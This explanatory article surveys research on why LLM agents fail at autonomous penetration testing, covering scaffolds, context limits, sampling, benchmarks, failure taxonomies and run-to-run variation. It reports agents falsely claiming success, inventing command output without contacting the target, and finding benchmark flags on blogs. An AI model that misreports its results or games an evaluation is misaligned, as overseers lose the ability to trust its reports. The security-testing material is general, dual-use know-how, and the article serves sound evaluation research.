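# How LLM agents fail at autonomous penetration testing

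## What an autonomous penetration-testing agent does

A penetration test is an authorised, simulated attack on a computer system, meant to find weaknesses that a real attacker could use. Skilled people have traditionally done the work by hand. A comprehensive test usually costs 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a comparison of 15 automated systems. Since 2023 researchers have tried to pass the work to large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes two papers from 2023 that met its criteria and 37 from 2025.

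Most of these papers are about agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, have software carry it out, and read the result. The software around the model is called the scaffold, and it supplies tools, memory, instructions and limits. The underlying model is called the backbone model. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its trace is the full record of the model's messages, its commands and their output. Some agents now complete long simulated attacks without help, but agents also lose track of their plans, repeat work and report successes they have not had. Researchers have used traces to build several taxonomies of these failures.

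### The stages of a test

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a widely used guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers agree on rules and goals and get management's approval before anyone touches the target. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that describes the weaknesses, rates their risk and recommends fixes.

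Research on agents mostly concerns the technical phases in the middle of a penetration test. During reconnaissance, the tester learns which machines are present and which services they run. A service is a program that answers requests over the network, such as a web server. Version numbers matter because the tester next compares the running services with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own knowledge. This comparison, like a scanner's output, identifies only possible weaknesses. In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit them to confirm that they exist.

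In exploitation, the tester confirms a specific suspected weakness by using an exploit, a procedure or program that takes advantage of it. A successful exploit often gives less than full control, so the tester may then seek greater rights on the same machine (privilege escalation) or use it to reach others (lateral movement). An attack path is the whole sequence of steps from first contact to the goal.

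A successful exploit often reveals more of the network, so NIST draws a loop from the attack stage back to discovery. NIST also advises a tester who cannot exploit one vulnerability to try another. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) describes this pattern as a broad search over possible ways in, followed by a deep search along promising ones. The tester has to keep judging which paths deserve effort and when to give one up, and many agent failures come from poor judgement about this.

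*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage for verifying results, in which the system must extract evidence that it has met the objective, such as the contents of a specified file. Verification deserves its own stage because a model can write that it has succeeded when it hasn't.

### The loop

Most agents follow a design known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The record starts with the scaffold's instructions and the task, which may be a single sentence or a web address. The model reads the record and writes its reasoning and an action. The scaffold extracts the action, executes it and appends the output to the record. The model then reads the updated record and chooses the next action. A run ends when the model declares the task finished, when the scaffold detects success, or when the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money. According to *Hackers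 or Hallucinators?*, a full test can take dozens or hundreds of operations.

The model retains nothing about the target between turns. Whatever the agent has learned about the machine is in the record, or in notes that the scaffold keeps and feeds back to the model. The simplest agents have no separate plan, so the growing record has to serve as one.

The record also mixes the model's own writing with real output from the target, and only formatting distinguishes them. The developers of EnIGMA, an agent for security puzzles, found that models sometimes wrote an action and then made up its result in the same response, without contacting the target. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* reports that this "soliloquizing" affected up to 38.4% of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on one older set of puzzles.

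### The context window

The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Windows have grown quickly. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives a typical range of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens for 2023 and 64,000 to 128,000 for 2024, when one Google model reached a million.

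A larger context window delays the problem but doesn't fully remove it, because models easily overlook material in the middle of a long text even when all of it fits. Penetration testing is prone to this because a detail from reconnaissance may become useful only dozens of steps later, when pages of scan results and error messages surround it.

Scaffolds therefore shorten the record. AutoPentest, described in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any terminal output longer than 30,000, which discards at least four fifths of it. Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT v2 starts to summarise less relevant material when the record nears 40% of the context window, and above 70% it deletes older parts after extracting their main findings. All such methods discard text before anyone can know whether it will matter. An overly simple summariser lowered EnIGMA's success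 rate by 2.6%.

### Sampling and temperature

A model produces an action one token at a time. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. One token is then sampled, meaning drawn at random according to those probabilities, and added to the text, and the process repeats.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

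*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Take two tokens whose scores differ by one point. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.65 times. As the temperature approaches zero the best-scoring token takes all the probability, so "temperature zero" in practice means always choosing that token.

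Small differences between runs grow because each sampled token becomes part of the model's next input. Two runs may start from the same record but differ by a word or two in their first action. The target then returns different output to each, so their later actions are based on different evidence.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation can remain. Hardware rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and a live target may respond faster or slower from one run to the next. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still reported the best of three trials, because penetration testing is "inherently non-deterministic". This is a reasonable way to measure what a system can do at its best, but a poor guide to what a single run will achieve. Happe and Cito recount how the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model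 the same prompt 100 times, asking it to look for a type of flaw in part of the Linux kernel's code, and the model identified the flaw in eight attempts. Anyone who had tried the prompt only once would most likely have concluded that the model could not find the flaw, though this task involved reading code rather than attacking a running machine.

### A run, step by step

Suppose an isolated practice machine runs a website and a file store, and the agent must report the contents of one protected file. In a successful run, the agent scans the machine and finds both services. It sees nothing promising on the website, so it turns to the file store, where it finds a forgotten note with the password for an ordinary account. It spends several more turns on the website before using the password to log in. It then notices that a misconfiguration gives this account access to the protected file, opens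 the file, checks that it is the right one, and stops.

Each of these moments offers a way to fail.

| Point in the run | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The survey returns a long output | The scaffold cuts out the line about the file store, or the model misreads it, and the store never enters the plan |
| The model chooses where to look first | Sampling sends different runs to different services, and one run may spend its whole budget on the website |
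| The scaffold executes a command | The command waits for input that never comes, or an error in the command itself looks like a fact about the target |
| The password joins the record | A later summary drops it, and the agent repeats the search or never logs in |
| A login attempt fails | The model cannot tell a wrong password from a badly formed attempt, so it repeats the attempt unchanged or drops a path that would have worked |
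| The agent opens a file | The model mistakes a similar file for the right one, or declares the task finished before opening any |

One fault can also cause another. An agent that never learned of the file store because an output was trimmed has good reason, based on its own record, to keep trying the website. Someone who reads only the last part of the trace will blame stubbornness instead of the trimmed output.

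### Assistants, single agents and teams of agents

Some systems leave part of this loop to a person. PentestGPT, from August 2023, is an assistant. The model suggests a step, and a person carries it out and passes the result back. The person can quietly fix a malformed command or decline a foolish one, so an assistant's results partly reflect the operator's skill.

A single autonomous agent runs its own commands and acts on the results without human help. Such agents are as old as the assistants. Happe and Cito date a prototype that attacked a vulnerable Linux machine on its own to July 2023, a month before PentestGPT. One model has to plan the attack, write each command correctly and interpret the output, all in one context window. This avoids losing information in handoffs between agents, but long outputs can crowd out the plan.

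Multi-agent systems typically divide the work between a planner that tracks the overall test, an executor that works on the target and a summariser that condenses the output, each with its own context window. Some systems run these agents in a fixed order, while others have a supervising agent that picks a specialist for each task. Dividing the work keeps each context window shorter, but details get lost when one agent hands over to another, and a planner's mistake can lead all the agents to pursue an approach that won't work.

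The boundary between single-agent and multi-agent designs is blurry. PentestGPT v2's developers class it as a single agent, although it includes a summariser that other teams would count as a separate agent. Multi-agent designs do not reliably perform better. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* tested 13 open-source systems on the same backbone model, and three single-agent designs placed in the top six on easy and medium tasks. Two general-purpose coding agents with minimal instructions outscored most of the specialised systems.

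### Where researchers test them

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles are the most common setting. The puzzle's designer hides a string of text, the flag, behind one or more weaknesses, and retrieving it proves success. According to Deng and colleagues, the 104 web puzzles in the XBOW collection typically take one to three steps. Each step is a distinct stage of exploitation and may take an agent many turns of the loop. CTF puzzles usually present one target, already identified, with no active defences, as He and colleagues point out. They are also solvable by design, whereas a real system may contain no exploitable weakness.

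Tests on single vulnerable machines are closer to real penetration testing. The machine often runs a complete operating system with several services, and the agent must get from no access to full control. One benchmark splits the work on 13 such machines into 152 subtasks, about twelve per machine. Some single-machine tests are much narrower. Yu and colleagues gave each system they tested a target, the catalogue number of a publicly known vulnerability and an explicit objective. This removes most of the search and isolates the ability to turn public knowledge into a working attack. No single-machine test can measure an agent's ability to move through a network.

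Researchers build networks of several machines to test these agents. GOAD imitates a company's Windows network with five machines, and Deng and colleagues count five to ten steps in successful attacks on it. The developers of the agent Incalmo built ten environments of 25 to 50 machines each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. That range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Both models solved it in every completed run with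 their cyber safeguards switched off.

Real engagements add constraints that even a good practice range leaves out. Radack (2008) explains in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that the organisation's IT staff do not know about a covert test while it is happening, so the tester must avoid detection, which takes time. Clients may forbid certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours. NIST also warns that testing can damage live systems or put them out of operation, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but not eliminate. An agent that repeats a failing command forty times wastes some money on a practice machine, but could interrupt the service on a hospital's booking system.

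## How researchers identify and count failures

Benchmarks usually report only the share of each agent's runs that succeeded, which doesn't show where or why the other runs stopped. In the earlier example of the practice machine, an agent that never notices the file store scores zero, and so does one that finds the password there but loses it twenty steps later. A developer would have to fix different problems in the two cases.

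A low score may also have little to do with the agent's skill. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, gathered examples from hundreds of agent logs and from published evaluations. Some agents lacked a tool the task required. Some models refused the task, and the benchmark scored the refusal as a failure. A scoring bug in one benchmark led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Scores can also be too high, as when agents working on capture-the-flag puzzles found the flags on blogs. Telling these cases apart requires reading the logs.

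### Coding a trace

Researchers call labelling traces "coding". In open coding, they start without a fixed list of labels. They read a sample of failed traces, note what went wrong in each, and group the notes into categories. From these they write a codebook that defines each label and explains how to handle borderline cases, then apply it to the remaining traces. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split a label when similar-looking failures had different causes or needed different remedies.

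Finding the mistake that caused a failure is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failures of multi-agent systems on general research questions. In each, they looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They had to judge from the log alone what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

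Because the labels depend on judgement, careful studies have two people code the same traces independently and then measure how often they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of traces on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each had applied the label at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly read values between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial agreement.

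The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. For one such label, Yu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 97% of 60 traces, yet kappa was only 0.65. This would happen if, for example, each annotator applied the label to three traces, two of them the same. They would then agree on 58 of the 60 traces, or 0.967. But two people who each leave a label off 57 of 60 traces would agree 0.905 of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.967 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.65.

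### An audit of 360 runs

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published the most detailed audit of penetration-testing agents so far. They built 20 tasks, each on an isolated target with one publicly known vulnerability. The vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2023 and are mostly in web software. The team tested three systems. PentestGPT is the assistant described earlier, and its human operator only carried out the commands it proposed and returned the output. PentestAgent is a small open-source autonomous agent, and EnIGMA is the autonomous agent for security puzzles. Each system attempted every task three times with each of two backbone models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs. The team swapped the models and added some logging but otherwise left the systems as published.

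The researchers then checked every trace by hand. They counted a run as a valid success only if its trace contained the evidence the task required, such as the contents of a particular file, and the agent had obtained it through the designated vulnerability rather than by guessing. Of the 360 runs, 69 met both conditions and 291 failed. The systems had reported 132 successes.

Two of the authors independently coded 60 of the failed traces and merged their labels into nine root causes. They then coded all 291, and a third expert helped settle disagreements by majority vote. The nine causes fall into four families:

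- Knowledge and grounding: the system ties the known vulnerability to the wrong part of the target, or cannot turn what it knows into a working exploit.
- Planning and path control: the system drifts away from the relevant attack path, or repeats steps that have already failed.
- Execution and tool use: the system uses a suitable tool wrongly, or relies on software that its machine does not have.
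- Evidence closure and verification: the system gets partway into the target but cannot produce the required evidence, or accepts weak evidence as proof of success.

Average kappa across the nine causes was 0.71 on the first 60 traces and 0.65 on the full set. The first figure somewhat overstates agreement, because the authors calculated it after converting both annotators' original labels to the merged categories. Agreement was highest, at 0.90, for tying the vulnerability to the wrong part of the target, and lowest, at 0.57, for wrong assumptions about the available software. Those assumptions are harder to judge because the annotator has to decide whether a missing program held up the run or was only a brief inconvenience.

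### Where the runs broke down

Yu and colleagues also assigned each failed run to one of five phases, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.73 on the first 60 traces. They chose the phase that contained the main obstacle, even if its effects appeared later. For example, if an agent picks the wrong page of a website and then sends it forty failed attacks, the run counts as a failure to confirm the attack surface, not as a failure to trigger the exploit. The attack surface is the part of the target through which an attacker can reach the vulnerability.

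| Phase | Failed runs that stopped here | Share of all failures | Share of the runs that reached this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering the target | 18 | 6.2% | 5% |
| Confirming the attack surface | 114 | 39.2% | 33% |
| Establishing preconditions, such as a login | 46 | 15.8% | 20% |
| Triggering the exploit | 102 | 35.1% | 56% |
| Verifying the result | 11 | 3.8% | 14% |

Failures to confirm the attack surface or trigger the exploit make up 74.2% of the total. Both steps require the agent to apply general knowledge about a vulnerability to a particular installation, which the authors regard as the systems' main weakness.

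The last column follows from the counts if every failed run completed the phases before the one in which it stopped. On that assumption, triggering the exploit was the hardest phase, since more than half of the 182 runs that reached it failed there. Verifying the result was also harder than its 3.8% share suggests, because only 80 runs reached that phase.

Few failures occurred at the discovery phase, partly because the tasks named the target and the vulnerability in advance. An agent that first had to search a network of fifty machines would probably fail at this phase more often.

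### Measuring partial progress

To give failed runs credit for the distance they covered, Yu and colleagues divided each task into between four and nine milestones. A milestone is a state that the agent must establish, and the agent may use any tools or commands to get there. Effective Progress is the share of milestones that a run validly completes:

Effective Progress = milestones validly completed / all milestones in the task

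Half of the 20 tasks have six milestones. Typically, the agent would have to identify the service, find the relevant part of it, confirm that the vulnerable function is reachable, prepare a request, trigger the vulnerability and extract the evidence. Suppose one run completes the first three milestones, makes forty failed attempts at the fourth and then announces success. Its Effective Progress is 3/6, or 0.5, because the failed attempts and the announcement earn no credit. A second run completes five milestones but never extracts the evidence, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. A third completes all six and scores 1. Across the three runs, the success rate is one in three and the average Effective Progress is 0.78.

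Two systems can differ widely on one of these measures and barely on the other. With GPT-4.1, EnIGMA succeeded in 21.7% of its runs and PentestGPT in only 6.7%, but their average progress was almost the same (0.444 and 0.423). Since every successful run counts as 1, EnIGMA's failed runs must have averaged about 0.29 and PentestGPT's about 0.38, so EnIGMA tended to fail earlier when it did fail.

Effective Progress has its own limitations. It weights every milestone in a task equally, so an agent gets as much credit for identifying a web server as for breaking into it. Each milestone is worth 0.25 on the shortest tasks and 0.11 on the longest. An agent may also get no credit for progress along a legitimate route that the researchers did not foresee, although they tried to credit equivalent steps.

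The measure also ignores cost. An agent gets the same credit for a milestone whether it needed three attempts or three hundred. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, devised a score for this missing part. For each subtask, they compare a model's use of tokens, attempts and time with the average of all the models on the same subtask, and add up the excesses:

*B* = max(0, *z*ₜₒₖₑₙₛ) + max(0, *z*ₐₜₜₑₘₚₜₛ) + max(0, *z*ₜᵢₘₑ)

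Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the model exceeds the average. A high score can indicate that an agent struggled with a subtask it eventually completed. But the score is relative, so a subtask on which every model uses the same resources scores zero.

### Capability gaps and complexity barriers

In February 2026 Deng and colleagues published a simpler scheme, which sorts failures by whether better tools would fix them. They ran five systems on the XBOW web puzzles, on 13 single machines and on the five-machine GOAD network, with four backbone models. The systems were PentestGPT, AutoPT, VulnBot, Cochise and an academic system called PentestAgent (not the PentestAgent in the later audit). They took 40 traces of unsuccessful attempts from each system, 200 in all. Two researchers coded the traces independently and settled their differences by discussion.

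They attributed 42% of the failures to capability gaps, which they call Type A. In these traces the agent describes the right approach but cannot carry it out, because it lacks a tool or some piece of knowledge, writes a malformed command, or misreads the output. They attributed the other 58% to complexity barriers, or Type B, in which the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run but plans badly or loses track of what it has learned. It may forget a password, commit too early to one attack path, or continue reconnaissance and never attack.

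The most common type of failure changed with the length of the task. Capability gaps made up 68% of failures on XBOW, where tasks take one to three steps, while complexity barriers made up 79% on GOAD, where they take five to ten. A short task requires little planning or memory, so most possible failures are in execution. In a longer attack, each stage depends on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

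The two benchmarks differ in type of target as well as length. XBOW consists of web puzzles and GOAD is a Windows network, so the agents needed different tools and knowledge. A cleaner test would vary the number of steps and keep the type of target the same.

The overall split of 42% to 58% also depends on how many traces came from each benchmark. With the same rates within each benchmark, a sample four-fifths from XBOW and one-fifth from GOAD would have put capability gaps at 59%, making them the majority.

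Deng and colleagues tested the division by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it had lacked. Its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, which confirms that better tooling can fix some failures. But the documentation removed only 11 points of the original 73% failure rate, or about 15% of the failures. If tooling could fix 68% of them, completion could have reached about 77%. Documentation is only one part of tooling, and an agent that gets past one fault may fail on another. Even so, the experiment supports the 68% figure much more weakly than it supports the existence of the category.

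The team also had a stake in this division, because its own agent, PentestGPT v2, has a tool layer meant to fix Type A failures and a planner meant to fix Type B. That doesn't make the division wrong, but it would be more convincing if another group had classified the failures in the same traces and reached a similar split.

### Why the percentages do not line up

| | Yu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
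|---|---|---|
| Failed traces | 291, every failure in the audit | 200, with 40 from each of five systems |
| Tasks | One known vulnerability each, named in advance | Web puzzles, single machines and a five-machine network |
| Categories | Nine causes in four families | Six patterns in two types |
| Labels per trace | As many as apply | One |
| Sum of the percentages | 436% | 100% |
| Reported kappa | 0.65 on the full set | None |

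The number of labels per trace affects failure counts the most. Yu and colleagues recorded every cause they found in a failed run, and their percentages add up to 436%, so an average failure had more than four of the nine causes. Deng and colleagues divided the same kind of failure into shares that add up to 100%, so each trace counts only once.

The same failed runs can produce different failure counts depending on how researchers label them. In a hypothetical set of ten failed runs, the agent writes malformed commands early in all ten and later loses a password in six. Researchers who allow several labels per run would report malformed commands in 100% of failures and lost information in 60%. If they label only the earliest fault in each run, they would report 100% and 0%. If they label only the fault that finally stopped the run, they might report 40% and 60%, which would make lost information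 the leading cause.

For this reason, the tool misuse that Yu and colleagues found in 39.9% of failed runs is not comparable with the 26% of failures that Deng and colleagues attributed to missing tools or wrong syntax. Yu and colleagues counted every failed run in which the problem occurred, while Deng and colleagues counted only the failures they judged it to have caused.

Schemes with a single label also differ in how they choose it. *EvoProbe* (2026), which tests agents on capture-the-flag puzzles, instructs its judge to select the earliest root cause. Li and colleagues use the stage at which the fault entered, or its first visible sign when the evidence is unclear. Methods vary partly because researchers have largely worked separately. According to *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), every study of why agents fail starts with labelling by hand and "builds its own throwaway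 tool".

### How much the labels depend on the people applying them

Written rules reduce disagreement between annotators but don't eliminate it. In a pilot round, Li and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. After they refined their rules, two human annotators reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the type of label and the source of the failures. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because a run with several errors may have no single cause of failure.

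Lohrasbi and colleagues asked five language models to judge the same traces, which came from agents moving through a simulated company network. Each judge had to name one primary cause of failure per trace. At least four of the five judges agreed on 12 of the 23 traces in the main comparison. In a few traces, the leading answer received only two votes. The researchers conclude that "some traces admit several plausible progress-limiting explanations". A table that lists one cause per run hides this uncertainty unless it also gives the votes.

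Longer lists of labels seem to make agreement harder. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI annotators labelled the type of failure across six kinds of task. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64, and two tasks with more complicated lists had some of the lowest values. A split into two types, like that of Deng and colleagues, may therefore be easier to apply consistently than nine separate causes, but nobody can check this without a kappa for their coding.

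Agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, either, because the annotators' shared codebook may omit the real cause. All nine of Yu and colleagues' causes describe something the system did wrong, so a target that crashed by itself has no obvious place among them. Yet of 1,196 failures that Li and colleagues collected from public software projects, 47.5% came mainly from conditions outside the agent, such as an external service that had stopped working. The rate may differ on an isolated practice machine, but a failed command looks much the same in a trace whether the agent or the target was at fault.

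Small samples can also miss rare problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined how many of its categories appeared in random samples of its 3,211 failed traces. Samples of 50 traces included every broad category but only 81% of the 26 detailed labels, and it took 500 traces to find 95%. Yu and colleagues built their codebook from 60 traces, so their four families are probably sound, but their nine causes may well leave out unusual ways that penetration-testing agents fail.

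Results depend on which systems researchers test as much as on which labels they use. Yu and colleagues found path drift in about nine in ten of EnIGMA's failures but in fewer than three in ten of PentestAgent's. The figure across all three systems is 56%, but it would have been 40% without EnIGMA. One of the three, PentestGPT, isn't an autonomous agent. Yu and colleagues chose the systems to represent different designs and don't claim that they are typical or the most mature available.

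Both studies also used backbone models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have solved entire simulated networks in AISI's tests, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of agents.

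## Different methods on repeated runs against the same target

An agent may attack the same target differently on every run, even when the task, model and scaffold stay the same. This variation is often harmless because many targets have more than one way in, but sometimes it decides whether the run succeeds. Telling these cases apart takes many runs of one agent against one target, and most studies include only a few. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, cites a survey in which earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times. Erdem ran each of four models 100 times.

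### Four hundred runs against one machine

The target was a virtual machine with three deliberately weak services: an online shop with a database flaw, a remote login service with an easily guessed password, and a file server that anyone could access and that held a file of login details. Every model used the same simple scaffold and instructions, and had at most 25 turns. The instructions named suitable tools and listed the stages in order, from the online shop to the file server. Erdem collected all 400 runs within 60 hours in March 2026 and used automatic rules to identify which services each run had exploited.

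| Model | All three services | Two | One | None | Usual first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Website (90 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 | Website (67 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 | File server (82 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 | File server (63 runs) |

With 100 runs per model, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the gap between Claude and GPT-4o-mini, but not the one between Gemini and Qwen.

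The ranking also depends on what counts as success. The file server counted as exploited once the agent had listed the file of login details, even if the agent never read it. Gemini read the file in only two runs, and Qwen in 60. If full success had required reading it, Gemini would have had at most two successes instead of 85.

Claude and Gemini mostly followed the order in the instructions, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen usually went to the file server first. Erdem doesn't try to explain this difference. The models that started with the file server often found the file with the login details early and tried them on the remote login service. GPT-4o-mini did this in 49 runs and Qwen in 57. Claude and Gemini never did, and instead guessed passwords for the login service before they had seen the file. Both methods earn the same score, but a client would want to know which one worked, since a weak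 password and an exposed file need different fixes.

### Counting distinct sequences

On every turn, the model labelled its action with a stage, such as reconnaissance or attacking the website. Erdem treated the list of labels from a run as its sequence and calculated a diversity ratio for each model:

Diversity ratio = distinct sequences / total runs

Over 100 runs, the ratio of distinct sequences to runs is 0.01 if every run follows the same sequence and 1 if no two do. Three of the models ran at the same temperature, 0.3. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 distinct sequences (a ratio of 0.98), Qwen 69 (0.69) and Gemini 48 (0.48). At most four of GPT-4o-mini's runs followed the same sequence as another run.

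These labels are coarse, so two runs with identical labels may have used different commands. A single extra turn on the website is also enough to create a new sequence. Longer runs have more places to differ, which probably contributed to GPT-4o-mini's high ratio, since its runs averaged 24 turns. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's runs varied more than Gemini's despite being shorter, at 12 turns against 16.

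The ratio also tends to fall as runs accumulate, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. An agent that chooses evenly among ten sequences would have an expected ratio of 0.65 after ten runs and 0.10 after 100. This makes it hard to compare Erdem's figures with those in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), where four models each answered 200 factual questions ten times. Those agents had only three tools, needed about five steps per question, and averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences per ten runs.

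To find where the runs diverged, Erdem calculated the Shannon entropy of the actions at each turn:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that took action *i* at that turn. The entropy *H* is zero if every run takes the same action. Otherwise, the runs are as spread out as if they had chosen evenly among 2ᴴ actions. For GPT-4o-mini, entropy reached 2.75 by the fourth turn, equivalent to about seven equally common actions. By the sixth it was 4.56, or about 24 actions, and it stayed high for the rest of the run. Erdem points to an early choice at the file server about what to do with the login details.

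Claude's successful runs were almost identical for the first nine turns. They differed sharply at turn 13, when the model was choosing what to do after breaking in. Variation that late is less likely to affect whether the attack works.

Agents on other tasks also tend to diverge early. In Mehta's experiment, runs of Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents' runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

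### What else differed between the models

Erdem held the target and the instructions constant, but several other conditions varied. The scaffold never set a temperature for Claude, so it ran at its provider's default of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3. Erdem therefore excludes Claude from the comparison of variety. Outages also cut 32 of Claude's 100 runs short after about three turns. Those runs were nearly identical, which made Claude look more consistent than it was, with only 28 distinct sequences despite its higher temperature. If those 32 runs count as one sequence, the other 68 contained 27 distinct sequences, a ratio of 0.40.

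The outages also distorted Claude's success rate. The provider's overloaded servers rejected 91 of 1,135 calls, and the scaffold did not retry them. This cut short 39 runs, none of which exploited all three services, while the other 61 all did. Claude's 61% therefore reflects the provider's capacity that night more than the model's ability. From the scores alone, Claude might have seemed erratic, since it exploited the website in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving agents simulated tools that behave the same way every time, so any variation must come from the model.

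The models also had different amounts of memory. Qwen received the full history of its run, while the other three received only the initial instructions and the ten most recent messages, or about five turns. The order of attack is a more likely explanation than this limit for why Claude and Gemini never reused the login details, because GPT-4o-mini had the same limit and reused them in almost half of its runs.

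If a model attacked the same service for three turns in a row, the scaffold prompted it to move to the next stage. The scaffold also intervened when three successive responses began with the same text. Some stage changes in the recorded sequences therefore came from the scaffold. Without these interventions, more runs could have become stuck, and the success rates might have been lower.

Finally, by the end of 2026 the models were small, old or both. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is small enough to run locally. The experiment shows that identical instructions can produce very different attacks, but not how much the strongest current models vary or how they would behave on a target with only one way in.

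### Why long runs rarely match

Two customers of Inspectra, an automated testing platform, each scanned unchanged code twice and got a different number of findings the second time. The platform's developers, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), attribute this in *Agentic Security* to ordinary sampling and give a limit on how often two runs can match.

Suppose a run involves *L* decisions, and the probability that two independent runs make the same choice is at most *k* for any one decision. To match throughout, the runs must agree on the first decision, then on the second given that they agreed on the first, and so on. Multiplying *L* probabilities, none of them larger than *k*, gives:

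*P*(two runs match throughout) ≤ *k*ᴸ

A value of *k* = 0.95 describes a fairly predictable agent. To reach it with two options at every decision, the agent would have to choose the more likely one about 97% of the time. Two runs would match at most 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time over 20 decisions, and at most about 0.6% of the time over 100.

GPT-4o-mini's runs were much less predictable than this. Its 100 runs produced 98 distinct sequences, so only two or three of the 4,950 possible pairs of runs matched. For runs of 24 turns, that corresponds to an average agreement of roughly 0.7 per turn, even though the comparison covers only stage labels.

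Noumi and colleagues argue that taking decisions away from the model, for example by having the scaffold sort files by a fixed rule, improves consistency far more than lowering the temperature. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because halving the number of decisions has about the same effect as halving the chance of a mismatch. With *k* = 0.95, cutting the decisions from 100 to 50 raises the limit from 0.6% to 7.7%. Keeping all 100 decisions but cutting the chance of a mismatch from 5% to 2.5% raises it to 8.0%. The argument therefore depends on how much a lower temperature changes *k* in practice. Noumi and colleagues expect only a small change but don't measure it. Erdem's results give them some support, since three models varied considerably at a temperature of 0.3.

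Matching throughout is also a stricter standard than a tester needs. Two runs that perform the same two scans in the opposite order don't match, though they may learn exactly the same things. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the findings instead:

Agreement = findings in both runs / findings in either run

If one run reports eight weaknesses and another reports ten, with six in common, together they have reported 12 different weaknesses and their agreement is 6/12, or 0.5. Two runs can score 1 on this measure even if they share almost no steps.

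### Variety that changes the outcome

Much of the variety in Erdem's experiment was harmless. GPT-4o-mini's 56 fully successful runs followed 56 different sequences, but all exploited the same three services. A higher diversity ratio also did not mean a lower success rate across models. GPT-4o-mini varied more than Qwen and succeeded more than twice as often.

On a larger target, different methods can lead to different findings. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, ran an agent six times for two hours each on GOAD, the five-machine Windows network. They stopped after two successive runs had produced no new accounts or leads. The attacks followed a similar broad order, but the details varied. The agent used 72 different command-line tools, and 58% of them appeared in only one run. It took over at least one user account in every run, and five different accounts across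 all six.

Happe and Cito conclude that the action sequences differ but the overall results converge. This is true of the pooled results, but the individual runs took over 3, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of the five accounts, an average of 1.8. A report based on any single run would have missed at least two accounts.

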